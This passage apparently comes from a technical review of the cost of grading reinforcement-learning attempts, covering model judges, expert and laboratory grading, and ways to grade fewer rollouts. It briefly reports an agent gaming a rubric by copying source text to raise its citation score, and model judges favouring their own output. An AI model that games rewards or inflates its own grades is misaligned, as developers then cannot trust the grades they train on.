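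Small judges were also adequate in other projects. Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with the 8-billion-parameter model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, their agent averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT judges and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, and still improved models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Its method also identifies which words led to each favourable verdict and rewards those words more, which takes an extra pass through the judge for every criterion the answer meets.

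Cost limited the number of criteria in *QUBRIC*. For a shopping assistant, the researchers wrote 18 general criteria, such as not recommending products that don't exist, in addition to the criteria specific to each question. Every criterion needed its own judge call for every rollout, so the main experiments used only five of the 18. With 32 rollouts per question, eight questions per step and 400 steps, the other 13 would have required about 1.3 million more calls.

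Using only the five criteria made the assistant less reliable. It invented product identifiers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 5.5% with all 18 criteria, and recommended products from the wrong category in 2.0% of cases, compared with 0.5%. This is unusually direct evidence that grading cost can determine what a developer rewards. The developer might have fitted the missing criteria into the budget by grading several in one call or by using the 32-billion-parameter judge instead of the larger one.

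### Paying for a second judge

Inexpensive judges can produce different training results. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five judges and identical rubrics. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, was the best judge. It also graded the test, but the ranking of judges was similar when another model graded it.

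Liu and colleagues then combined two judges. Each reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5. The system uses the probability p(k) that the judge assigns to each rating k to calculate

expected rating = sum of k × p(k)

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the rating)

The reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5. If the ratings differ by more than a set threshold, the system replaces the reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group, which gives the disputed answer an advantage of zero.

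With this method, the model scored 0.364 on HealthBench, 0.025 more than with the best single judge. The gain depended on discarding the disputed answers, because the model scored only 0.330 with the same two judges when those answers were kept. Averaging the ratings of a different pair gave 0.307, between the scores from using each of those judges alone.

The gain may be smaller than reported. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for the pair with averaged ratings, the score on 1,000 HealthBench questions was 0.314 with no answers discarded, 0.273 with 2% discarded, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. It is hard to see why the score would fall, rise and fall again as more answers are discarded, so much of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. They also chose the medical threshold using questions from the benchmark on which they reported the final result.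 On a set of difficult science questions, where they used separate questions to choose the threshold, the combined judges scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five runs.

The second judge adds little cost, since two judges that each rate the whole answer need two calls per rollout, compared with 7.5 for one judge that grades 7.5 criteria separately. For an agent, the discarded rollouts could cost more than the second judge. In the science experiment, the chosen threshold removed 24% of answers. If each rollout cost $7.50, as Erdil and colleagues estimate for long tasks, discarding that share would waste an average of $1.80 per rollout, which could pay for a model judge to read the whole transcript more than once.

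### What it costs to train a research agent

Most open research agents are trained with reinforcement learning on short questions whose answers are easy to check. *DR Tulu* trains on questions that call for a full report. For each question, the agent makes up to ten searches or other tool calls and produces eight reports. A model compares the reports and adds criteria for strengths and faults that the existing rubric missed, such as copying text from sources to improve the citation score. The system drops criteria on which all eight reports score the same. To limit grading costs, it caps the number of added criteria and keeps those that best distinguish between reports.

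The finished agent, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9. The best earlier open agent had 30 billion parameters and had trained mainly on short questions. It scored 50.0, partly because its reports had no citations. Training on reports also improved *DR Tulu*'s average on short questions from 58.0 to 61.3.

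The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, or about $81,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a similar agent, gives a lower cost for *DR Tulu*, more than $30,000, probably because it refers to a shorter run of 1,900 steps. At 256 reports per step, the lower figure works out to a little over 6 cents per report.

Search accounts for at most a sixth of this. *OffSeeker* (2026), which estimates the search costs of such projects, uses a price of $1 per 1,000 calls, so ten calls would cost 1 cent. If the rubric has ten criteria and the judge reads 3,000 tokens for each, at 40 cents per million, grading a report would cost 1.2 cents, or about a fifth of the total. If the judge sees only the finished report, the grading cost doesn't rise when the agent searches for longer.

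Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) made grading both cheaper and more detailed in *RubricEM*. Their agent divides its work into planning, research, review and writing, and the judge scores all four stages in one call. Each batch needs 256 calls to score the trajectories and 32 to write the rubrics. They estimate that the judge costs 60–70% less than in *DR Tulu*, where it examines only the final answer but scores each criterion separately. Their agent needed 10,368 GPU-hours, about $31,000 at the same rate, so the judge was probably a small part of the total cost.

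*DEEPRUBRIC* saved much more by reducing the number of reports. Its agent matched *DR Tulu*'s average on three benchmarks after 140 steps instead of 1,900, with about a seventh as many rollouts. The project cost about $1,700, including $180 for all paid calls to outside models and services, so paid grading made up at most 11% of the total. *DEEPRUBRIC* attributes the faster progress to better rubrics, which it builds from a tree of evidence about each question. The two projects also prepared their models differently before reinforcement learning, so the rubrics may not explain all of the difference. Still, if grading was about a fifth of *DR Tulu*'s cost, a free judge would have saved only about 20%, whereas *DEEPRUBRIC* cost about 94% less.

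## Professional and laboratory work: when the grader is a person or an experiment

A model judge can grade a research report for about a cent once someone has written down what a good report contains. But for much professional and scientific work, the most trusted grade still comes from a practitioner or a physical experiment. Two evaluations OpenAI published in 2025 show what practitioners' grades cost, and contract laboratories advertise prices for testing proteins.

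### What a practitioner's verdict costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and end in a deliverable such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. To grade a model, practitioners in the same occupation compare its deliverable with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which.

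On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, a grader's first comparison took an average of 109 minutes. At median wages that time costs $86, which is probably an underestimate because the graders were unusually experienced. A person took 404 minutes to do the task, at a cost of $361, so grading took about a quarter as long. The paper's ratios imply that GPT-5 produced a deliverable in four and a half minutes for 76 cents, which means the grade cost 113 times as much as the attempt.

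Each model made three attempts at each task, and three people graded each attempt. If every comparison took 109 minutes, evaluating one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The true figures may be lower, since graders should work faster on a task they already know.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Its agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8%. The gap is larger than it looks because ties count as half agreement, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. For a rough conversion to accuracy, ignore ties and suppose that each comparison has a correct verdict and that graders err independently. If an expert is right with probability q, two experts agree with probability

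q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

This gives q = 0.82 for the experts, and the same reasoning gives 0.74 for the automated grader.

Some of the automated grader's errors are probably systematic, and a developer could not remove those by averaging several grades. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, so self-preference may not be the whole explanation. The automated grader was also unsuitable for 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access or programming languages other than Python.

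### Grading a replicated paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a longer task, replicating the results of a machine-learning paper without seeing the original code. The agent submits its code with a script that runs all the experiments, and a fresh machine runs the script before grading. A rubric divides the replication into pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 416 per paper, which cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's.

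Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Starace and colleagues base their cost estimate on 12 hours at $100 an hour, but 12 hours seems low for "tens of hours". They compared several models with the experts on five papers. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Cost per attempt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $1,200 | Taken as correct |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
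| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |

OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini graded almost as well as o1 for 8% of the price. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400. Having an expert grade it cost three times as much as the attempt, and using o3-mini cost about a sixth as much. The ratio of expert grading cost to attempt cost is far lower than in *GDPval* because the attempt is expensive.

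Starace and colleagues also tried two ways to make the model judge cheaper. Merging the lower levels of the rubric, so that the judge scored groups of criteria together, cut the cost to a tenth. The score hardly changed on one submission, but they found the results unsatisfactory in other cases. Grading only the code, without running it, reduced the cost of grading to about $10 and removed the need for a GPU.

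Grading the code without running it loses a lot of information about whether the replication works. In one set of full evaluations, o1 earned 43.3% of the available credit for writing correct code, 4.5% for executing it and nothing for matching the papers' results. A developer who rewarded the code alone would be rewarding programs that mostly failed to reproduce anything. Across papers, o1's scores on the code-only version correlated only weakly with its full scores (0.48, where 1 is perfect).

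### From an evaluation to a training run

OpenAI needed about 2,000 expert comparisons to evaluate one model on *GDPval*. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of a modest training run for computer-use agents. That run has 200 updates of 256 attempts each, so it needs 51,200 grades. The table applies the two evaluations' costs to a run of that size.

| | *GDPval* tasks | *PaperBench* tasks |
|---|---|---|
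| Generating the attempts | $39,000 | $20 million |
| Grading by experts | $4.4 million | $61 million |
| Expert hours | 93,000 | 614,000 |
| Grading by o3-mini | – | $3.4 million |

A large AI company could afford $4.4 million, although 93,000 hours is about 45 years of full-time work for one person. But for a larger run, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, grading the 5.3 million answers used at *GDPval*'s rate would cost about $460 million, three quarters of what the expert-work supplier Mercor took in during the first half of 2026. The grading would also take about 4,600 people a year.

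Adding graders would shorten the wait only up to a point. Even with 256 qualified people available at every step, grading would take 109 minutes per update. Two hundred updates would take about nine weeks of eight-hour days, whereas GPT-5 could generate all the attempts in 15 hours.

Experts could grade faster in training than they did in the evaluation. GRPO only requires a comparison of the attempts in a group, so one person could read the request and its reference files once and rank all 16 deliverables. If the first took 109 minutes and each of the others took 20, a group would take under seven hours instead of 29. Grading would still cost about $20 per attempt, 27 times as much as generating it.

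### Paying the expert once

Labs therefore use most of this expertise before training starts. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), labs contract doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks, write reference solutions and specify how to reward an attempt, often with a rubric. These contractors grade the model's output only in some cases. Their time becomes a fixed cost, and the marginal cost of grading is the cost of running the model judge.

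*GDPval* has a simple version of this arrangement. A professional produces one deliverable for $361, and the automated grader can compare any number of attempts with it. The rubrics in *PaperBench* took much more work. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the original paper's authors corrected it, often over several rounds. Each rubric took several weeks and "many tens of hours" of labour.

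Suppose the rubric takes 60 hours of work, which costs $6,000 at $100 an hour. Spread over a single group of 16 attempts, it adds $375 per attempt. Adding o3-mini's $66 brings the cost of each grade to $441, instead of $1,200. Spread over five training runs with 64 attempts each, the rubric adds only about $19 per attempt.

Writing enough rubrics is the harder problem. If the run of 51,200 attempts makes 16 attempts at each task and never reuses a task, it needs 3,200 tasks. Writing a rubric for each would cost $19 million, nearly as much as generating the attempts, and take 192,000 hours. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help, and found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

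Better models could reduce the work of writing rubrics. Starace and colleagues expect a more reliable judge to need less detailed criteria. In 2025 they found that models could help people understand a paper but could not write a dependable rubric from start to finish. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, start-ups were trying to automate the work, but people still wrote most rubrics. For research reports, model-written rubrics already work well enough that *DR Tulu* used them to train a strong agent. Grading the replication of an experiment requires more exact criteria, so writing those rubrics may take longer to automate.

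### What the rubric did not foresee

An expert who reads a finished deliverable can object to anything in it, but a rubric's author has to anticipate the faults. A fault the author didn't anticipate lowers the agent's score only if it also breaks a listed criterion.

In *GDPval*, for example, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, apparently because some characters did not display properly. Someone writing criteria for a legal memo or a sales forecast would be unlikely to anticipate this, but a practitioner would notice it on opening the file. A judge that read only the extracted text might miss it even with a criterion for professional appearance. OpenAI removed the squares by changing the agent's instructions after someone had spotted them.

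A rubric can also penalise good work. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many rubrics for the same paper would be equally valid, because somebody has to decide which results matter and how much. An agent that found a better experiment than the paper's would earn no credit for it, and might lose credit for omitting the original. This is reasonable for replication, since the task is to reproduce what the paper did. It would be a serious defect in a reward for original research, where the most valuable result may be one the expert did not expect.

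Developers can revise rubrics as new behaviour appears, and *DR Tulu* uses a model to do this. But if only an expert can recognise the new fault, some of the expert's time becomes a recurring cost again.

Some projects avoid rubrics by choosing tasks whose results a program can measure. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks. The agent gets 12 hours and up to $200 to buy computing and data, then submits a working model, which a program scores on hidden test data. Nobody has to spend weeks writing criteria for each task, but the score covers only the submitted model's performance, so an agent would lose no points for misunderstanding why its method worked.

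### Testing a protein

In laboratory work, the trusted grade is a measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes tests of small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, while specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The laboratory company Onava found that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). When the model redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 designs bound.

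The laboratory has to make each protein before testing it. Adaptyv Bio, a company that sells such tests, translates the sequence into DNA, assembles the DNA, and uses the protein-making machinery of cells to make the protein. Instruments then measure how strongly the protein sticks to its target. Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies* gives Adaptyv's price as $119 to $215 per design. At that rate, OpenAI's 322 tests would cost between $38,000 and $69,000, or roughly $1,100 to $2,000 per binder found.

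Naughton estimates that generating 50,000 designs with BoltzGen, an open-source design program, costs $3,000 to $6,000, or 6 to 12 cents each. A test therefore costs at least a thousand times as much as a design. BoltzGen is a specialised program rather than an agent, and the ratio would be smaller for an agent that reasoned about every design, because each design would cost more.

The usual response is to score all the designs by computer and test only the best. Naughton advises keeping at most 100 of the 50,000, but warns that no known score reliably predicts how tightly a protein will bind. In a competition to design binders for a Nipah virus protein, only 1% of BoltzGen's designs passed the laboratory test, while eight of another program's nine designs passed.

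Low success rates make laboratory rewards less useful for training. At a 10.9% success rate, 16% of groups of 16 designs would contain no binder, assuming independent results. A developer who saved money by testing only four designs per group would get no binder in 63% of groups. OpenAI's rate is for candidates that specialised models had already screened, so an unscreened group would probably do worse.

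Laboratory tests sometimes produce no grade. In 2026 Anthropic had two companies make and test binders that its Claude models had designed for 16 targets. One target clumped together under test conditions and neither company could get a usable measurement, so 120 of the 1,440 designs had no result. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and success rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 80%.

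Even a successful binding test is only a proxy for what a drug developer wants. Adaptyv Bio lists the later stages: the protein must be stable and practical to manufacture, have the intended effect in cells and then in more realistic models, and finally be safe and effective in patients. Each stage is harder than the last. At $119 to $215, the binding test is among the cheaper grades available in biology.

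### When the grade arrives late

A binding test costs about as much as one or two hours of an expert's time, but the results take days or weeks. skills.sh's *Adaptyv Bio Foundry API*, a guide for software developers, gives Adaptyv's turnaround as about 21 days. GenScript's *Meet the AIDD Agent* advertises binding data in as little as four days. Twist Bioscience's *For AI drug discovery* gives five business days for proteins made without living cells and 8 to 14 for those made in mammalian cells.

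If every update had to wait for new results, 200 updates would take over two years at four days each and more than 11 years at 21 days each, even if the tests were free. A developer could pay for more tests per update, but the proteins would take just as long to produce.

Testing in larger batches would shorten the delay. With the four-day service, ten rounds of 5,120 designs would provide the same 51,200 grades in 40 days, if the laboratory had the capacity. The tests would still cost $6 million to $11 million at Adaptyv's rates. But each round would have to support 20 updates, so the last update in each round would use designs from a model 19 versions old.

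Training methods can partly correct for old data by weighting each attempt by

probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that produced it

This correction works while the two models are similar. If an attempt contains 1,000 tokens and each has become 1% more probable, the whole attempt is about 21,000 times more probable, and a weight that large would dominate the batch. GRPO and PPO avoid this by applying the correction to each token separately and limiting its size. Training is more stable as a result, but the correction no longer fully accounts for how much the model has changed.

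Updating the model while other attempts are still running, as in software repair, can keep a delay of minutes from holding up training. If results take three weeks, a developer could train on other tasks in the meantime, but the model would then have changed even more by the time the results arrived.

### Learning from laboratory results

A measurement remains valid after the model that proposed the experiment has changed. A protein that bound its target in March will still bind it in June, even if the current model would no longer propose it. Developers can therefore learn from old results using methods other than on-policy training.

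The simplest way to use experimental results is to give them as text to a model that has already been trained. In 2025 OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of experiments, which made it 79 times more efficient. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes a larger project that used an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six months, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. That is 70% of the number of grades in the training run above, so automated laboratories can approach the volume that training needs when each experiment is simple.

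In both projects the model used earlier results to choose the next experiments. This needs no reward for each attempt, and a newer model can continue from the same records. But what the model learns stays in those records, so it may find a better recipe for one protein without becoming better at designing experiments in general.

Reinforcement learning could make the improvement more lasting, but few public projects have tried it with new physical experiments. The campaign with Claude did not use it. Adaptyv Bio calls the campaign an "open-loop experiment" and names learning from each batch as the next step. According to Kourabi and Patel, the start-up Periodic Labs is building a laboratory to supply rewards for training, and its models will test ideas in increasingly realistic simulations before anyone pays for an experiment. Clark describes another start-up, Petrichor, whose laboratory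 is meant for models that AI companies are training to do science.

A third option is to turn past results into a grader. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this for machine-learning research. A language model uses records of real experiments to predict how much a new proposal would help, and the reward is based on that prediction. Each grade takes one model call instead of a training run. Repeated proposals rank below all other valid ones, so the agent cannot keep earning credit for the same promising idea.

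The same design would remove the price and delay of laboratory grading, except for the experiments needed to build and update the records. But in protein design, the predictor would have to be better than the scores developers already use. In its work with Retro Biosciences, which studies ageing, OpenAI warned that computer-only evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean better proteins.

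## Grading only some of the attempts

When each grade takes a practitioner's time or a laboratory test, a developer can look for a cheaper judge or grade fewer attempts. Grading fewer requires deciding which attempts are worth grading. Researchers first worked out this problem for simple agents with a handful of options.

### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented in 2016, give the agent an extra choice. At every step it picks an action and also decides whether to pay a fixed price c to see the reward. It tries to maximise

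total reward − c × number of rewards it paid to see

Rewards that the agent doesn't look at still count towards the total. It may be doing badly without knowing it.

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good, and the experimenters must decide whether to continue the trial.

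Suppose the standard treatment is worth £10,000 to each patient. The new one has a 25% chance of being worth £12,000 and a 75% chance of being worth £9,000, so its expected value is £9,750. Without more information, doctors should use the standard treatment.

Suppose also that a single evaluation would settle how good the new treatment is. Trying it on one patient costs £5,250, including the fee and an expected loss of £250. There is a 25% chance that the evaluation reveals a gain of £2,000 for every later patient, so the evaluation is worth an average of £500 per later patient. The doctors should therefore pay for it if 100 patients are still to come, since it is then worth £50,000, but stop if only five are, since it is then worth £2,500.

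Observing another reward therefore becomes less valuable as fewer decisions remain. Krueger and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed set of options, the best plan is to observe every reward up to some point and none after that. An agent that skips an observation has the same information at the next step and less time to use it, so observing can't become worthwhile later if it wasn't already.

Real evaluations are noisy, and one result seldom changes which option seems best. An agent that considers only the next look will often value it at zero and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to keep paying as long as

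c × m < α × expected loss from committing now

where m is an estimate of how many looks in a row it would take to change the agent's mind, and α is a constant that the designer tunes. If it took five evaluations in the medical example, they would cost £25,000. With α set to 1, the doctors should continue when 100 patients remain, since committing now has an expected loss of £50,000. They should stop when 20 remain and the expected loss is £10,000. In simulations this rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given price, but it held up better than the others when the price changed.

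Counting each look as a loss of c also makes the problem harder in principle. Normally, trying the worse of two nearly equal options loses almost nothing, because the rewards are nearly the same. But now each look needed to tell them apart adds c to the loss, however close the rewards are. The worst-case loss over n rounds then grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the loss over a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

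Some standard methods fail completely. Schulze and Evans point out that taking an action and requesting to see its reward always scores lower than taking the same action without the request. An agent that learns the value of each choice by trial and error will therefore learn never to request a reward. They also show that some rewards are not worth requesting, however small the penalty. If every route to the goal starts with the same ten steps, the rewards for those steps cannot help the agent choose between routes.

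The rule about stopping for good does not apply to training a language model, because it assumes that the options stay the same. Every update produces a model that may behave in ways nobody has graded yet.

### Rewards that nobody can see

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general problem in which some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. For example, a human supervisor may never work evenings, or sensors may cover only part of a building. The agent can sometimes reveal a reward, say by pressing a button, and it has to learn when this works.

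In their example, an agent can take one of three paths. The right path leads to a snake, and the upper path leads to gold bars. The left path leads to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent will never see which. It tries the left path until it is confident that the result will stay hidden, then assumes the worst and takes the gold. Formally, the agent looks for the plan that does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

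If the agent assumed the worst from the beginning, it would also avoid rewards that are difficult but possible to see. The algorithm prevents this by reserving some of its exploration for making rewards visible. But if the chest was on the left, the agent still misses it. An agent trained this way would avoid any method whose results nobody can grade, even if that method were the best.

### Learning from a small share of behaviour

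Christiano and colleagues took a different approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Instead of leaving most behaviour without a reward, they used a small number of human judgements to train a model that could reward all of it. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from simulated robots and Atari games, and chose the better one. The reward model learned to predict their choices using

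probability of preferring clip 1 = e^(R₁) ÷ (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. The agent then trained on the model's rewards. People saw less than 1% of its behaviour, and about 900 comparisons, or less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the most useful clips to grade by training several reward models and asking people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. This did not reliably beat choosing clips at random, and on some tasks it did worse. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, which worked badly. In Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had not been trained on such rallies, and no new comparisons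 were collected to correct it.

### Saving grades or saving rollouts

Recent methods for language models cut different parts of the bill.

| Method | Effect on grading | Effect on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Buy correct answers for selected questions | Fewer answers to buy | Same number, but many go unused |
| Predict the reward from an unfinished attempt | A model judge replaces the final grade | Shorter |
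| Stop groups that are likely to score alike | Fewer grades | Some end early |
| Branch where a critic has most to learn | Probably more grades | Same budget, spent differently |
| Score every action | Many more grades, each very cheap | Unchanged |

Which of these is useful depends on the grader. Software tests cost almost nothing to run, so only savings on rollouts matter much when tests do the grading. If an expert charges $100 to grade each attempt, shorter rollouts would make little difference to the total cost.

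### Buying some of the answers

If a developer doesn't know the answer to a mathematics question, it can have the model attempt the question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. This requires nothing beyond the rollouts, and it works at first because the model's most common answer is right more often than its answers are on average.

When most attempts agree on a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, which strengthens the false consensus the next time the question comes up. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this in several models. The accuracy of the consensus fell steadily, and then performance collapsed. When they removed the questions with a wrong consensus, training remained stable, so the false answers were the main cause.

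Wang and colleagues therefore obtain the correct answer for some questions and rely on consensus for others. To decide which answers to obtain, they compare the advantages the attempts would get if graded against the consensus with those they would get if graded against the correct answer. Suppose that four of eight attempts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9, and that 15 is correct.

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage under the consensus | Advantage under the correct answer |
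|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 15 | 3 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

The gap is the square root of the summed squared differences over all eight attempts, which is 5.3. The largest possible gap for eight attempts is 5.7, so the consensus pushes the model in almost exactly the wrong direction. If none of the attempts had been correct, grading against the correct answer would give every attempt an advantage of zero, and the gap would be 2.8. Obtaining the correct answer would then prevent the harmful update from the consensus, but the model would learn nothing from these attempts.

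Nobody can calculate this gap before buying the answer, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a method called CARE:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely the consensus is to be right. It uses the model's internal states, the lengths of the attempts and how the answers are distributed.
2. The questions with the most reliable consensus, usually a quarter of them, keep it as their answer, with less weight where the classifier is less sure.
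3. For the rest, another classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which gives an expected gap.
4. The developer buys answers for the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to a budget of 20% of all questions, and drops the others from the update.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Model size | Untrained | Consensus only | 20% of answers, chosen at random | 20% of answers, chosen by CARE | All answers |
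|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the answers, CARE produced 85% to 95% of the improvement that came from having all of them. Getting answers to randomly chosen questions brought no clear benefit over consensus alone, because false consensus answers to the remaining questions still harmed training. Training only on the randomly chosen questions worked better than adding consensus answers for the rest.

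*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of answered questions instead of choosing which questions to get answers for. It records how the model's success rate on each question changes over training. For unanswered questions, it replaces the success rate with the share of attempts that agree with the consensus answer. If an unanswered question's curve over training is similar to the average curve for answered questions, the consensus is probably correct, and *TRAPO* includes the question in the update.

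Yang and colleagues' model, trained on 4,000 answered and 12,000 unanswered questions, averaged 45.6 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for a model trained on 45,000 answered questions. They write that their method did better on every benchmark, but their results show it slightly behind on two, AIME 2024 and AMC. A model trained on the 4,000 answered questions alone scored 43.1, so the other 41,000 answers added only 2.4 points. Most of those answers were therefore redundant, which makes the experiment a fairly easy test of whether a method can do without them.

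The same research group later found that TRAPO used only about 12% of the unanswered questions whose consensus was reliable. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies more of them by checking whether the model's internal states resemble those from known correct or incorrect attempts. Its reported average gain over the strongest earlier method is 4.1 points, again with 10% of the answers.

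All three studies created the scarcity artificially by hiding most of the known answers to mathematics questions. Wang and colleagues also used logic puzzles. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks, where two difficulties arise.

Consensus only works when separate attempts can produce the same answer, as they can with a calculation. Eight legal memos will all differ, so voting can't identify the correct one.

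The other is that these methods reduce the fixed cost of grading. Once a developer has bought the correct answer to a mathematics question, a program can use it to grade every attempt, in this run and in later ones. An expert who has to read every deliverable is a marginal cost, because a verdict on one attempt doesn't grade the others. CARE also drops about 55% of questions after the model has attempted them. This matters little for short mathematics answers, but at $7.50 per rollout, eight unused attempts would waste $60 for each dropped question.

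### Scoring an unfinished attempt

Long attempts often go wrong early. A coding agent that misdiagnoses a bug in its first few actions may spend the next 50 repairing the wrong file. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Before the Rollout Ends* that agents often corrected small mistakes but rarely gave up a wrong diagnosis. This makes it possible to predict the final reward before an attempt ends.

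Contextual Early Reward stops every rollout after 40 turns, where a turn is one action and its result. A model judge then scores the unfinished attempt against a rubric written for that task, and must cite evidence for each criterion. One criterion might be whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code. If the judge cannot tell the attempts in a group apart, the system discards the group and samples another.

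Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three experiments, each with 250 training tasks and 200 test tasks.

| Training method | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full rollouts, graded by tests | 49.7% |
| Full rollouts, graded by tests, but updating only on the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Rollouts stopped at 40 turns, graded by the judge | 51.6% |

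The early reward led by 1.9 points and used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, counting the judge's tokens. It used fewer because the average attempt took 37 turns instead of 60, and the system discarded 9.9% of groups instead of 34.3%. Fewer groups were discarded because the judge could often distinguish between attempts that had all failed the tests or all passed them. Together, these differences reduce the number of turns per usable group by about 55%.

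The gain in performance is less certain than the saving. The margins of error, about one point for each method, account for chance in the evaluation but not for differences between repeated training runs. With only 250 tasks, ordinary training also stopped improving early, which may have favoured a reward that gives partial credit.

A more basic limitation is that the rubrics depend on finished attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them by comparing earlier rollouts that had been completed and tested. The 52.7% does not include the cost of those rollouts or of writing the rubrics. A developer who trains on the same tasks many times can spread this cost, but every new task requires more finished rollouts.

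The judge's scores also differed a lot from the test results. The judge preferred the successful attempt in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs with different test outcomes, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may be useful, since an agent can investigate a bug well and still fail later. But the agent never earned a reward for anything after turn 40, which could matter much more on a task that depends on careful checking at the end than it did here.

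In software repair, this method replaces a grade that costs a fraction of a cent with a more expensive one, and covers the added cost with savings from shorter rollouts. It would reduce grading costs only if a few expensive grades could produce rubrics that worked for many later attempts.

### Stopping groups that agree

A group of attempts that all receive the same reward is useless for training, so developers screen out tasks likely to produce such groups, as Huawei did with its software repair tasks, or discard the groups afterwards. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) try to detect these groups partway through the attempts.

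In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks such as cleaning a sponge and putting it on a shelf. The model made a group of eight attempts at each task, with up to 30 actions per attempt. In 39 of 100 sampled groups, all eight attempts received the same reward, and the share of such groups stayed at around 40% during training.

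After ten actions, their system compares every pair of attempts in the group. It counts the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. If the average across pairs is below 0.12, or little more than one difference in ten actions, the system stops the group, because attempts that have done almost the same thing so far will probably all succeed or all fail.

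In the sample, this rule would have stopped 21 groups, of which 17 had equal rewards and four would have provided a training signal. The rule missed 22 of the 39 uninformative groups, usually because the attempts failed in different ways. Its accuracy varied by type of task, from perfect to no better than chance.

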